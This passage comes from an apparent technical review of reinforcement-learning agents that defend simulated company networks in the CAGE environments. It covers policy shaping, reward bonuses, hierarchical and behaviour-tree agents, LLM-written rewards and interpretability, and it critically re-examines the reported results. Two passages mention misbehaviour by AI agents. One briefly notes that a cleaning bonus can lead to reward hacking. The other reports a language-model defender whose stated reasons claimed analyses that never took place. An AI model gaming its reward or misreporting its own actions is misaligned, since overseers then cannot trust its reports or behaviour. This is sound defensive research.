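A fixed $\alpha$ diverts the agent even when nobody is attacking the protected servers. The team's adaptive rule avoids this by setting $\alpha$ to 1 when the agent observes that an attacker has disrupted a server belonging to the chosen aim, and to 0 otherwise. The team acknowledges that the agent therefore switches between two complete policies instead of mixing them. A more refined rule could choose values in between.

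For comparison, the team also trained agents with a bonus for protecting the servers:

$$r_t = \tilde{r}_t + \lambda\, b_t$$

Here $\tilde{r}_t$ is the CAGE 2 reward, rescaled to keep training stable, and $b_t$ is 1 if the chosen action improves the aim and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was at most 3. Every new aim or weight meant training new agents, which policy shaping is supposed to avoid. The bonus resembles the cleaning bonus that can lead to reward hacking, but there is no sign of that on the small network, where agents trained with it kept damage to the servers very low.

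The team trained five agents for each setting and ran 100 rounds per evaluation on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. Rounds lasted from 200 steps on the smallest network to 500 on the largest. One attacker wandered through the network looking for the three servers, another wandered but targeted only the operational server, and three more had the network layout and went straight for the servers tied to one aim. The team trained separate agents for each network size, so the experiments don't show whether an agent trained on a small network could defend a large one.

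### What an alignment score of 0.52 means

The team's main measure is the alignment score, the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that favoured the given aim. Full shaping, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1, scored about 1.0 on every network. The training bonus scored 0.91 on the smallest network but far lower on the larger ones. The adaptive rule scored 0.51 to 0.52, and a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 scored about 0.51. The unshaped agent scored zero.

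Most of this follows from the definitions. Software that calculates which actions favour confidentiality and then picks them will score perfectly on a test that uses the same calculation. Choosing at random between a policy that scores 1 and one that scores 0, with probability $\alpha$ of choosing the first, should score about $\alpha$, and it does. The adaptive rule's score of 0.52 suggests that it used the alignment policy for about half the steps, but does not show whether those were the right steps.

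The score also gives credit for unnecessary actions. Full shaping scored 1.00 over whole rounds, including the opening steps, when the attacker could not yet have reached any of the three servers, so the agent must have earned credit for acting on servers that had nothing wrong with them.

Resilience drop is a better measure because it counts damage. Cadet and colleagues defined it to show how much an attack sets back an organisation's aims. With weights $w_i$ for the aims, costs $c_{ij}$ for a disruption of server $j$ that affects aim $i$, and $n_j$ for the number of disruptions of that server in a period, it is

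$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\, c_{ij}$$

so lower is better. The table gives the results on the 16-machine network when the agents put confidentiality first and the attacker wandered in search of the three servers.

| Defender | Alignment score | Resilience drop | CAGE 2 reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained, no shaping | 0.00 | 0.61 | −588 |
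| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −991 |
| Full shaping | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 |
| Training bonus, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 |

Every method that took confidentiality into account roughly halved the damage. Raising the alignment score from 0.52 to 1.00 made almost no further difference. The training bonus gave the same protection with the smallest loss of reward.

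The adaptive rule looks better against the attacker that knew the layout and went straight for the confidentiality servers. The resilience drop was 0.28 with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5, 0.16 with full shaping and 0.17 with the adaptive rule. Full shaping had a reward of −3,383, while the adaptive rule got −368, not far below the unshaped agent's −317. This is the strongest result in the study for switching policies on demand, but it barely shows in the alignment score, which was 0.53 for the adaptive rule and 0.52 for the fixed $\alpha$. However, the training bonus cut the resilience drop to 0.01 with a similar reward of −375.

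### Three servers in place of three aims

The Kitware team set the weights at 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability, with equal costs for all servers. Disrupting the authentication server once then counts as 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, because the server belongs to all three aims. Disrupting the database server counts as 0.8, and disrupting the web server counts as 0.4.

Against the wandering attacker, agents that put integrity first barely improved on the unshaped agent, with resilience drops of 0.51 to 0.57 compared with 0.61. This is because they left the database server undefended, and a disruption there counts twice as much as one on the web server, which the confidentiality agents left undefended. If all the remaining damage fell on the undefended server, the attacker disrupted that server on roughly 70% of steps with both kinds of agent, so the agents mostly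 changed which server it hit.

With equal weights, the database and web servers would have counted the same, and confidentiality would have lost most of its apparent advantage. The team attributes its weights to a paper by Cadet and colleagues, but the March 2025 version of that paper uses either equal weights or 0.8 for availability and 0.1 for each of the others.

In a real incident the three aims conflict whenever a server needs restoring, but in these experiments they differ only in which servers they cover. The availability aim covers the same servers as the confidentiality aim, plus the web server. The adaptive agents protected this larger set less completely and lost more reward doing so. The scoring also counts restoring a compromised server as a gain for availability, even though the simulator interrupts the service for a step. The study shows that shaping can make an agent prioritise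 chosen machines. It hardly tests whether shaping can influence the choice between keeping a suspect server running and taking it offline, which is the decision an operator would most want to influence.

### The price depends on the attacker

Adaptive shaping barely affects the agent's performance when the attacker ignores the protected servers. Against the attacker that targeted only the operational server, the unshaped agent averaged −729 on the smallest network, and the adaptive agents averaged between −716 and −731. The average fell to between −804 and −817 with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, and to about −2,970 with full shaping.

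Against the attacker that was looking for the three servers, stronger shaping lowered the agent's score slowly at first and then steeply. When the aim was confidentiality, going from no shaping to an $\alpha$ of 0.5 reduced the score by about 400 points, and going from there to full shaping reduced it by another 2,660. The team puts the bend in this curve at an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the aim and the attacker.

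Surprisingly, full shaping earned less than an agent that only monitors. Under the published formula, an agent that restores a machine on all 200 steps loses 200 points, but the gap is 449. The attacker's behaviour may account for the rest. Cadet and colleagues found that an attacker who reaches an undefended critical server tends to stay and disrupt it repeatedly. The attacker would therefore spend the round on servers that the reward doesn't count if the defender only monitored. A defender that keeps cleaning those servers may push the attacker towards machines that the reward does count.

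The rewards need to be interpreted cautiously because at least one is too low to fit the published formula. On the largest network, full shaping for availability averaged −47,764 over 500 steps, or about −96 per step. Under the formula, the penalty for a step would be only about 72 even if the attacker controlled all 61 machines, every machine counted as a server, and a disruption and a restore happened in the same step. The software presumably penalises more than the formula shows, perhaps taking off 10 points for each disrupted machine. CAGE simulators have differed from their documentation before, and until someone checks this one, the rewards are safer for ranking agents than for working out what caused the losses.

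### Larger networks

On the small network, the training bonus does at least as well as shaping after training, so the case for shaping after training depends on how the two compare as the network grows. The contrast is greatest when the agents put availability first and face the attacker that wanders in search of the three kinds of server. The number of protected servers grows with the network, from three to twelve.

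| Machines | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience drop, adaptive rule | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Resilience drop, training bonus | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Reward, adaptive rule | −1,842 | −5,353 | −11,206 | −17,074 |
| Reward, training bonus | −1,146 | −2,513 | −2,974 | −2,938 |
| Reward, only monitoring | −3,199 | −5,483 | −8,343 | −9,248 |

The training bonus works well on networks of up to 31 machines but fails on larger ones. The team suspects, plausibly, that agents receive the bonus too rarely to learn from it when they have hundreds of actions to choose from. The team trained for longer on the larger networks but tried no $\lambda$ above 3, so a stronger bonus might have worked there. For confidentiality, the bonus failed less completely than the alignment score suggests. On the largest network, agents trained with the bonus had an alignment score of only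 0.06, yet their resilience drop was 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the adaptive rule.

The adaptive rule keeps protecting the twelve servers, but the rest of the network fares much worse. At 46 and 61 machines, its reward is far worse than that of an agent that only watches. The team describes the adaptive approach as a balanced and practical solution to the trade-off. That description fits the smallest network, and it fits attackers who ignore the protected servers or take the direct route to them. An operator who switched a 61-machine network to "availability first" while an intruder was roaming around it would protect the chosen servers but, by the measure the agent was trained on, lose more elsewhere than if the agent's defences were off.

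### Acting before the damage

The adaptive rule changes the agent's priorities only after harm has occurred. If the attacker disrupts the database server in one step, the agent can respond in the next step at the earliest, and until then it follows a policy that gives the database no priority. This delay may be tolerable for availability, because a web server that comes back quickly has lost only a little time. It is less acceptable for confidentiality, because restoring a server doesn't recover records that someone has already copied.

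The rule also depends on detecting that a server has been hit. In Le and Stadler's model of the standard CAGE 2 network, a disruption raises no new flag for the defender. On a real network, staff would soon complain about a web server that had stopped working, but a thief might read a database without visibly disturbing anything.

Experiments by Cadet and colleagues suggest that acting earlier can greatly reduce disruption. Their ordinary PPO agent let the attacker disrupt critical servers an average of 99 times per round. The average fell to 29 when the agent had to choose a recovery action as soon as it found signs of compromise, and to 2 when it also set up decoys in advance. These agents learned with the extra rules in place, so their results are only loosely comparable to those of a rule added after training. Based on its own results, the Kitware team also recommends acting earlier,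 by raising $\alpha$ at the first signs of compromise. It has not yet tested such a rule, which would switch on more often, sometimes because of false alarms.

No one has tested the method with an operator. The researchers chose one aim before each round and kept it to the end. A simple rule did the switching, and nobody had to decide under pressure that confidentiality now mattered more than availability. An operator would also have to understand how an $\alpha$ of 0.7 will affect the network, which the weighted coin makes hard to predict for any particular step.

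### Preparing several policies in advance

Avoiding slow retraining is a weaker reason to use policy shaping if an organisation can train policies for different priorities before an attack. O'Driscoll and colleagues, mostly at the British firm Roke, trained eleven policies on a CAGE 2 network with extra user machines and enterprise servers. Each policy gave different relative weights to keeping the attacker out and keeping services open to simulated users.

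The policies offered different trade-offs between security and user access. The most defensive policy scored −687 for security and 2,360 for access. Another roughly doubled access to 4,817, while security fell to −1,159. The most permissive policy raised access only a little further, to 5,498, while security fell to −4,577. An operator could interpret these scores more easily than a value of $\alpha$, because they show what the organisation gains and gives up under each policy.

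O'Driscoll and colleagues also swapped policies halfway through a round of 512 steps, from full defence to full access and the other way round. In both cases, the agent's results changed direction after the swap. The researchers illustrated this with single rounds and didn't measure how well the new policy performs on a network that the old one has left half compromised. The approach also needs much more computing as objectives are added. Eleven policies at four hours each take about two days, and covering three or four objectives in the same detail would take far longer.

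A single network that takes the desired balance as an input would remove the need for a menu. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this with a Pareto-conditioned network, which learns to produce actions that match a requested result for each objective. It took 48 hours to train, and when they requested eleven different balances, it mostly produced the same one. They attribute this to randomness in the simulation, which made it hard for the network to learn whether a good result came from its actions or from luck.

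Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, had more success with goals as inputs. The team, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, wrote 43 pairs of a goal and a metric in a formal planning language. The goal is a condition that is either true or false at the end of a round, and the metric adds up things to avoid, such as unnecessary actions or interrupted services. With $x$ for the metric, the reward for a round is

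$$r = \frac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} + \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the agent meets the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent scores at least 0.5 if it meets its goal, however much disruption it causes, and at most 0.5 if it doesn't. The formula therefore clearly ranks meeting the goal above avoiding disruption, whereas the order of priorities in the CAGE 2 reward is less clear. One of the harder goals requires the agent to lure the attacker into a decoy network and convince the attacker that it has compromised something real, with as few actions and interruptions as possible.

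The agent trains on a range of networks, attackers and goals that become harder as it improves. On a simulated network of 200 machines, an agent trained this way handled a previously unseen flooding attack better than an agent trained specifically against that attack. When there was no attack, however, training on a single fixed task preserved service quality better. Molina-Markham and colleagues gave the agent the number of its current goal along with its observations. When they compared ways of doing this, they used only six goals, which the agent could master reasonably well. They didn't change the goal during an attack. An operator could choose only goals that someone had written down and the agent had practised, whereas Kitware's method can take a new goal at any time if someone can score the actions for it.

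## Analysts' knowledge built into the agent: hierarchical defenders and model-written rewards

Ranking the payroll database as the most important asset doesn't specify how an agent should protect it. Analysts know much about how to do this, such as that a malicious file on a server is stronger evidence of an intrusion than one odd connection. Designers can build this knowledge into an agent in five places.

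| Where the knowledge goes in | Example on a company network |
|---|---|
| Division of the task | One part of the agent investigates machines and another cleans them |
| Inputs | The agent sees which machines hold known malicious files, as well as the raw alerts |
| Actions | The software rules out a second restore while a server is still rebuilding |
| Reward | Setting up a decoy costs 20 points, because an expert considers decoys expensive |
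| Demonstrations | The agent learns to copy what analysts did in recorded incidents |

Putting analysts' knowledge into the reward is risky. In the Turing Institute's experiments, detailed rewards often produced worse defenders than very simple ones. Expertise may work better in the structure of the task than in the reward, and much of the evidence for this comes from CAGE 4.

### Splitting the job in CAGE 4

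In CAGE 4, five agents defend a company network whose size changes from round to round. Each looks after one to three of the seven defended zones. An eighth zone, a contractor's network, has no defender, so the attacker always has a base. The team loses points when simulated employees can't use a service, when the attacker stops the operational service, and when an agent performs a restore. Actions take time, and a restore occupies an agent for five of the round's 500 steps. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*.

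*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) divides each agent's work between two learned sub-policies. One investigates machines, and the other recovers them by removing malware or restoring them. A master policy chooses which of the two acts at each step. In the best version, the master policy is a hand-written rule that chooses recovery if a machine has an indicator of compromise (a trace of an intrusion, such as a malicious file) and investigation otherwise.

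Suppose an alert reports a suspicious process on a file server. No malicious file has been found yet, so the rule calls the investigating policy, which may choose to Analyse the server. If the analysis reveals a malicious file, the rule calls the recovery policy, which chooses between Remove and Restore. The recovery policy handles only machines with clear signs of compromise, so it has much less to learn than a single policy that must pick from as many as 242 actions.

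Singh and colleagues also changed the agent's inputs. The simulator reports each alert only once, so they kept a list of alerts that no recovery had yet dealt with. They added malicious files, ranked by the level of access they implied, and contacts with decoys. In tests on an agent that learned the task without dividing it, the list improved the reward by 12%, the malicious files by a further 42% and the decoy contacts by a further 11%. Every agent in the table below had these inputs, so comparing their scores doesn't show the effect of what may be the experts' largest contribution.

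| Defender | Score, default attacker | Score, attacker focused on the operational service | Recoveries of infected machines | Recoveries of clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written master rule | −129.5 | −173.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Learned master policy, same sub-policies | −181.6 | −278.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Master and sub-policies learned together | −237.6 | −350.2 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| No division of the task | −179.8 | −247.2 | 10.5 | 28.0 |

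The version with the hand-written rule beat the undivided learner by 50 points against the default attacker and by 66 to 110 points against three variants. Dividing the task didn't help by itself. With a learned master policy, the team scored about the same as the undivided learner, and it did much worse when all the policies learned at once. The learned master policy could have learned the hand-written rule, since it chose between the same two options, but it didn't. Singh and colleagues report that this master policy trained three to five times faster than the undivided learner. That comparison appears to leave out the training time for the sub-policies, which had already learned under the hand-written rule.

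Much of the rule's advantage may come from avoiding needless restores. Nearly three quarters of the undivided learner's recoveries were on clean machines, compared with about a quarter under the rule. The counts in the table are probably per agent, because the audit found that the rule-based team requested 37 restores per round. If so, the undivided team made about 150 more recoveries per round. Each restore loses one point, so the penalties would account for the whole 50-point gap if only a third of those extra recoveries were restores and the rest were removals, which carry no penalty.

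The audit confirmed the headline result, scoring the released agents at −131.3. Against an attacker that gains full control faster and keeps returning to machines it already holds, their score fell to −842.8, about six times the original loss. The expert-led defender still scored higher than KEEP, the other baseline, which fell to −1,115.7.

### Orders to a busy agent

CAGE 4 discards any order that reaches an agent in the middle of an action, so Singh and colleagues' software blocks everything except Sleep until the agent is free. When the audit switched this block off in the trained agents, they carried out exactly the same actions as before, but the score fell by 146 points per round, all of it from penalties for restores that never happened.

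The same kind of knowledge matters during training. The audit trained KEEP from four starting points, with and without a check for whether the agent was busy. The agents without the check scored higher after 100 training updates, but from 200 updates onwards they scored lower in all four cases, by 63 to 460 points.

Anyone who intervenes from outside faces the same delay. The audit tested a scripted supervisor that had access to the true state of the network and ordered restores on compromised machines. With Singh and colleagues' agents against the harsher attacker, only 36% of orders took effect when the supervisor sent them immediately, and the score rose by 99 points. When it waited until the agent was free, 99% took effect and the score rose by 415. An analyst wouldn't see the true state and would probably gain less. But the supervisor had the same information in both tests, so the larger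 gain came from timing, and an operator's screen needs to show when an agent can accept an order.

### Rewards written by a language model

Experts need time to write a reward, and more time to adapt it to each kind of attacker. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 for both tasks. They worked with a network of 15 machines in Cyberwheel, a simulator by Oesch and colleagues. The defender could set up a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

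The researchers gave the model a description of the simulator and the reward file that human experts had written. They prompted it to act as an expert in cyber operations, listed the defender's actions and asked for changes that would make the defender more proactive. The model's first answer rewarded the agent for every decoy. The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys still carried a penalty, and this became the second proactive defender.

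They also asked the model for "aggressive" and "stealthy" versions of the attacker, and it changed the points for each of the attacker's moves. Reaching the final goal was worth 50 points in the experts' file, 150 in the aggressive version and 15 in the stealthy one. Both new versions added another 50 on every later step. The defender loses these points if the attacker hits a real machine, and gains points if it hits a decoy.

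| Defender's reward | Do nothing | Set up a decoy | Remove a decoy | Delay, experts' attacker values | Delay, stealthy values | Delay, aggressive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | 0 | −20 | −1 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Proactive, first version | −5, then −1 per step | +20, then +2 per step | −10, then −2 per step | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, second version | −5, then −1 per step | −5, then −0.5 per step | −10 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

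The delay is the number of steps within which the attacker reached its goal in 5% of test rounds. Mukherjee and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 100 steps per combination, so each figure depends on the two or three rounds in which the attacker was fastest. They don't report the share of attacks that the defender stopped.

They conclude that an operator should use the experts' defender against an ordinary attacker and switch to the second proactive version against a stealthy or aggressive one. The experiment can't support this, because it had only one attacker, which followed the same script throughout. The researchers' charts show that its behaviour hardly changed. Only the points in the defender's reward changed, so the table compares nine reward functions against the same opponent. The defender trained with the best of them held the attacker off for three steps longer than the one trained with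 the experts' original.

Setting up decoys more often didn't necessarily delay the attacker for longer. Under the aggressive values, the first proactive version set up decoys on 39.5% of steps before the first successful attack and the second on 22.4%, but the second delayed the attacker for longer. Under the stealthy values, the shares were almost equal, at 35.1% and 34.2%, and the second version again did better.

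A reviewer could have found problems in both sets of numbers by hand. In the first version, a decoy placed at step 10 earns 20 points at once and about 180 more by the end of the round, before discounting, whether or not it fools the attacker. Under the experts' values, the defender loses 50 points when the attacker succeeds on a real machine. The second version is meant for a defender with limited resources, but placing a decoy loses no more points than doing nothing at first and fewer on every later step, so the agent never saves points by waiting.

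Mukherjee and colleagues' procedure makes such a check optional. It includes an optional step in which experts refine the model's numbers, and they describe no separate expert review. The only correction they report is their own second request, after the first version had made decoys profitable.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, give the language model much less power over the reward. During training on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, their software periodically shows the model up to 20 recent steps in which the attacker had just reached a new machine. In CAGE 2 the model recommends Analyse, Remove or Restore for particular machines. If the agent's own choice in such a situation matches the advice, its reward becomes

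$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + 0.01\,w(a_t)$$

where $w(a_t)$ is 1 for the recommended action and lower for related ones. A bad recommendation can therefore add at most 0.01 to the reward for a step, while an unnecessary restore still costs 1. The software rejects answers outside the permitted vocabulary, but no person checks whether the advice is sensible. After training, the agent runs without the language model.

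The advice mostly made learning faster. After 100,000 training steps on CAGE 2, the advised agents scored −61.3 against the attacker that heads straight for its target, compared with −89.7 for ordinary PPO. After 300,000 steps the gap had narrowed to −17.9 versus −21.5, and the scores against the exploring attacker were −28.6 and −30.4. It isn't clear how much of this came from the model. When the model didn't mention a newly compromised machine, the software gave the full bonus for restoring it, and Martinez and colleagues didn't test that fixed rule without the model.

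### Learning from what analysts did

A record of good work could spare experts from having to put their knowledge into rules or numbers. In imitation learning, an agent learns to choose the action that a person took in the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning goes a step further and estimates the reward that would explain the person's choices. A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose well. The probability of a sequence of situations and actions $\tau$ then grows with its total reward:

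$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)}$$

The algorithm searches for a reward $r$ that makes the recorded sequences likely. For example, if analysts isolate an infected payroll server within minutes but leave an infected lobby display until morning, the estimated reward should put more weight on the payroll server. That estimate could be misleading if the analysts left the display only because they were busy.

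Very few published studies seem to train a network defender on analysts' recorded actions. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) proposed inverse reinforcement learning on recordings from the Tularosa Study, but mainly to predict attackers. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) includes a security test on a network of eight machines, where the defender learns while playing against a simulated attacker. Because that attacker is the "expert", the good result is little evidence about learning from analysts. Cognitive models that imitate human choices in laboratory games come closer, as does software that learns from analysts' feedback on alerts.

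Suitable records are probably hard to obtain. A log may show that someone isolated a server, but not that a colleague had just phoned to say the server was due for replacement. An agent trained on the log would have only the alerts to account for the decision.

### Reading back what an agent has learned

People can also learn from a trained agent by studying what it does. Foley and colleagues began with the two CAGE 2 attackers, for each of which they had a specialist defender. A chart of the attackers' moves suggested a simple rule for choosing between the defenders: if the attacker scans two different machines within the first four steps, use the specialist for the exploring attacker.

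This rule picked the right specialist in all 1,000 test rounds. A learned controller from the team's earlier design, which chose again at every step, was right 30% of the time against one attacker and 43% against the other. The choice matters because one specialist scored −13 against the attacker it had trained on and −270 against the other. But the rule only has to distinguish between two known attack scripts, and it would still assign one of the two specialists to a third attacker.

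To study the defenders, Foley and colleagues hid one kind of input at a time. Hiding information about the attacker's access to machines lowered the score of the specialist for the exploring attacker from about −18 to −781, while hiding information about scans lowered it to −45. They also used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It ranked the attacker's access first and scans second.

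Foley and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned to remove attackers. It shows that the agents respond to intrusions, but not whether they respond well. A defender that restored every suspicious machine and one that first checked for a false alarm could both depend heavily on the same input. The agents had also never trained with an input missing, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the collapse.

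In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two CAGE 2 entries, CARDIFF and the third-placed Mindrake, and learned more by recording the true state of each machine before and after every action. About 56% of CARDIFF's actions were Removes, but only about one in 200 of these targeted a machine where the attacker had the ordinary user access that Remove can end. Remove carries no penalty, and the agent mostly used it when there was no successful break-in to deal with.

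In both agents, about 65% to 70% of Restores were used on machines where the attacker had only ordinary user access, so Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well. An engineer could turn this into a rule to try Remove first, but should find out why the agents avoided it. In Le and Stadler's model of the task, the defender can't always tell what level of access the attacker has, which makes Restore the safer choice. Emerson and colleagues found that several of the defender's actions didn't work as intended in the original simulator, so the agents may have learned to work around a bug.

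Language models explain their actions in words, which are easier to read but must also be checked against what happened. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) put a language model into CAGE 4 and collected a reason for each action. In one round, 101 of 499 reasons fell into a group in which the agent noted that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an Analyse anyway. According to the audit, the simulator discards orders given during that setup. Someone who read only the reasons would wrongly believe that the agent had examined the machines.

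Some recent designs make explanation part of the agent. *DeepXplain* (2026) builds explanations into training, arguing that nothing in the training of existing defenders ties their policies to evidence people can interpret. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses signals about how interpretable a decision is to help determine whether the agent may carry it out. The explanation method's accuracy then matters more, because a plausible but wrong explanation could let a harmful action through or delay a necessary one.

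### Structure or scores

The CAGE 4 competition gives some support to the view that expertise belongs in the agent's structure. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules. It came fifth, so the four entries above it presumably used such rules. But all of them faced the simulator's scripted attacker, and fixed rules work better against a scripted attacker than against one that adapts.

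Martinez and colleagues add evidence that well-meant hints in the reward can slow an agent down. They tested potential-based shaping, which is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Their potential was lower when more important machines were more badly compromised, much as an analyst might rank them. After 300,000 training steps, even the best of three shaping strengths scored worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four combinations of task and attacker. But agents trained with the team's own small bonuses, which also change the reward, scored better than PPO in all four. An expert's hint in the reward can evidently help if it is small and tied to a particular situation.

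None of these studies compares an agent given knowledge through its reward with one given the same knowledge through its structure. Singh and colleagues' rule of dealing with infected machines first could also have been written as a reward bonus for prompt recovery, and comparing the two versions would directly test whether it matters where the knowledge is added. Without that comparison, the agent with the rule may have performed better because the rule was good advice rather than because it was built into the agent's structure.

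Knowledge built into an agent's structure can also fail. Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy that could block traffic between zones, which stops an attacker from spreading but also stops employees from working. They had no firm rule for when blocking was worthwhile. Their master rule still recovered infected machines first, but otherwise it chose randomly between investigating (75% of the time) and controlling traffic (25%). Training with this rule became unstable, and a learned master policy did better.

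They then removed the penalty for employees who couldn't reach a service, and trained the agents further against an attacker that crossed between zones more often. The agents blocked traffic four times as often, and the hand-written rule worked well again, but only because lost work no longer counted. On a real network it would count, so before an expert could write a sensible rule for blocking traffic, someone would have to decide how much lost work to accept in return for containing an intruder.

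## Specifications that can be checked: behaviour trees and runtime monitors at Vanderbilt

The most useful part of Singh and colleagues' CAGE 4 defender was a one-sentence rule to recover infected machines if there are any and otherwise investigate. An engineer can check a rule like that before the agent runs. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have tried to build a whole defence agent around readable rules, with neural networks where rules are hard to write. They have also added an alarm for situations that the agent's training didn't cover.

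### How a behaviour tree runs

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches below a single root. Game and robotics programmers use these trees widely. At regular intervals, called ticks, the program starts from the root and works through the branches from left to right. Each node it visits returns one of three results: Success if a condition holds or an action has worked, Failure if not, and Running if an action needs more time.

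The inner nodes determine which branch runs next. A sequence runs its children in order and succeeds only if all of them succeed. A fallback tries its children in order until one succeeds, and fails only if they all fail.

Suppose the root is a sequence with two children: the condition "Malware on the file server?" and a fallback that holds two actions, "Delete the malware" and "Rebuild the server". If the server is clean, the condition returns Failure and the sequence stops without running either action. If the server is infected, the fallback tries deletion first. If deletion fails, it starts the rebuild, which returns Running until the server is back. A reader can see from the tree alone, but not from a neural network's weights, that the agent never rebuilds a clean server and never starts a rebuild before trying deletion.

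### One tick of the Vanderbilt agent

In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built a tree of this kind for CAGE 2 and put neural networks in some of its leaves. They call it an evolving behaviour tree.

Suppose the attacker has been exploring the user machines one by one and has just turned towards the operational server. The root of the tree is a sequence, and its first child is a fallback that handles strategy. A neural network reads the last five observations and labels the attacker as exploring or direct. If the label is unchanged, the fallback succeeds at once and the tick moves on. Here the label changes, so the fallback runs its second child, which switches to the defence policy for the direct attacker.

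That policy is another neural network, trained with PPO. It reads the current observation and picks one of 52 actions, such as restoring ENT-2, the server that leads to the factory. (The researchers cut the usual 145 actions down to the ones they considered meaningful.) The remaining branches cover analysis, decoys and mitigation. Each has a condition that lets its action run only if the policy has chosen that kind of action. In this example, the tick skips analysis and decoys, and the mitigation branch sends the Restore action to the simulator.

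| Part of the tree | What it does | Rule or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy check | Labels the attacker from recent observations | Learned |
| Strategy selection | Swaps in the matching defence policy | Readable rule |
| Choice of action | Picks an action and a machine | Learned, one network per attacker |
| Conditions on the three branches | Let only the chosen kind of action run | Readable rules |
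| Decoy branch | Picks which decoy to place on the machine | Fixed rule |
| Analysis and mitigation branches | Carry out Monitor, Analyse, Remove or Restore | Carry out the learned choice |

Potteiger and colleagues display the tree as it runs, so an observer can see when the agent changes strategy or places a decoy. Most learned defenders don't show this much. But the network chooses the action and the machine before the readable branches run, and those branches mostly pass the choice along. The display would show that the agent had switched to its defence against the direct attacker and decided to mitigate, but not why the network picked ENT-2. Nothing in the tree stops the network from picking the operational server on a false alarm.

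### Breeding the tree

Potteiger and colleagues used genetic programming to arrange the branches. This method starts with a set of candidate programs, keeps the ones that score best, swaps parts between them, makes random changes, and repeats. Scoring thousands of trees in CybORG would have been slow, so the team invented a simpler game, Cyber-Firefighter.

The game takes place on a random network of ten nodes. A fire starts at one node, and any unprotected node next to a burnt-out one takes four steps to burn out itself. The defender can place a drone on a node to see what is happening there, activate the drone to see the surrounding nodes, or put fire retardant on a visible node that hasn't burnt out. These moves correspond to placing a decoy, analysing a machine, and removing or restoring. A tree $x$ earns the score

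$$F(x) = c_v\,|I| - c_l\,|x| - c_f \sum_{t=0}^{T} B_t$$

where $|I|$ is the number of visible nodes, $|x|$ is the number of nodes in the tree itself, $B_t$ is the number of burnt-out nodes at step $t$, and the three constants set the weights. The middle term favours small trees, which are easier to read.

The search bred trees for 200 generations, and the team repeated it five times. The best tree scored −19.45, the same as a tree an expert had drawn by hand. The researchers conclude that the method can match expert knowledge. However, people had already supplied the five actions, the four conditions and a starting tree that handled strategy selection. The search only arranged the pieces, and with just nine of them, that is the smaller part of the design. The team compared different trees only in the fire game, so another arrangement might do better in CAGE 2.

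### Attackers that switch strategy

CARDIFF also has one policy for each of the two standard attackers. It watches the first few steps of a round, picks a policy and keeps it. Potteiger and colleagues exploited this with an attacker that explores until a random step between 10 and 30, then heads straight for the operational server.

Over 1,000 rounds against this attacker, CARDIFF averaged −32.03 and the tree-based agent −19.56, an improvement of 39%. A version that received the exact time of the attacker's switch from the simulator averaged −17.84. The learned strategy check therefore achieved about 88% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the switch.

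Against attackers that never switched, the tree-based agent did slightly worse than CARDIFF. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of running the tree, but the simulator doesn't penalise the defender for computing time. Small differences in how the two sets of policies were trained seem a more likely cause.

The gain against the switching attacker comes from checking the strategy throughout the round instead of once at the start. CARDIFF could have done the same without a behaviour tree, but the experiment did not test such a version. The tree makes the check a visible component that an engineer can inspect or replace. The check covers only two attack scripts, as did the rule that Foley and colleagues used to choose a specialist.

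### An alarm for unfamiliar situations

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added a runtime monitor to the tree. It is supposed to raise an alarm when the agent is out of distribution, meaning in a situation unlike those it met in training. At each step, the monitor looks at the previous observation $s_{t-1}$, the defender's action $a_{t-1}$ and the new observation $s_t$. The change is out of distribution if it was too rare in the training record:

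$$\Pr\big((s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \rightarrow s_t\big) < \rho$$

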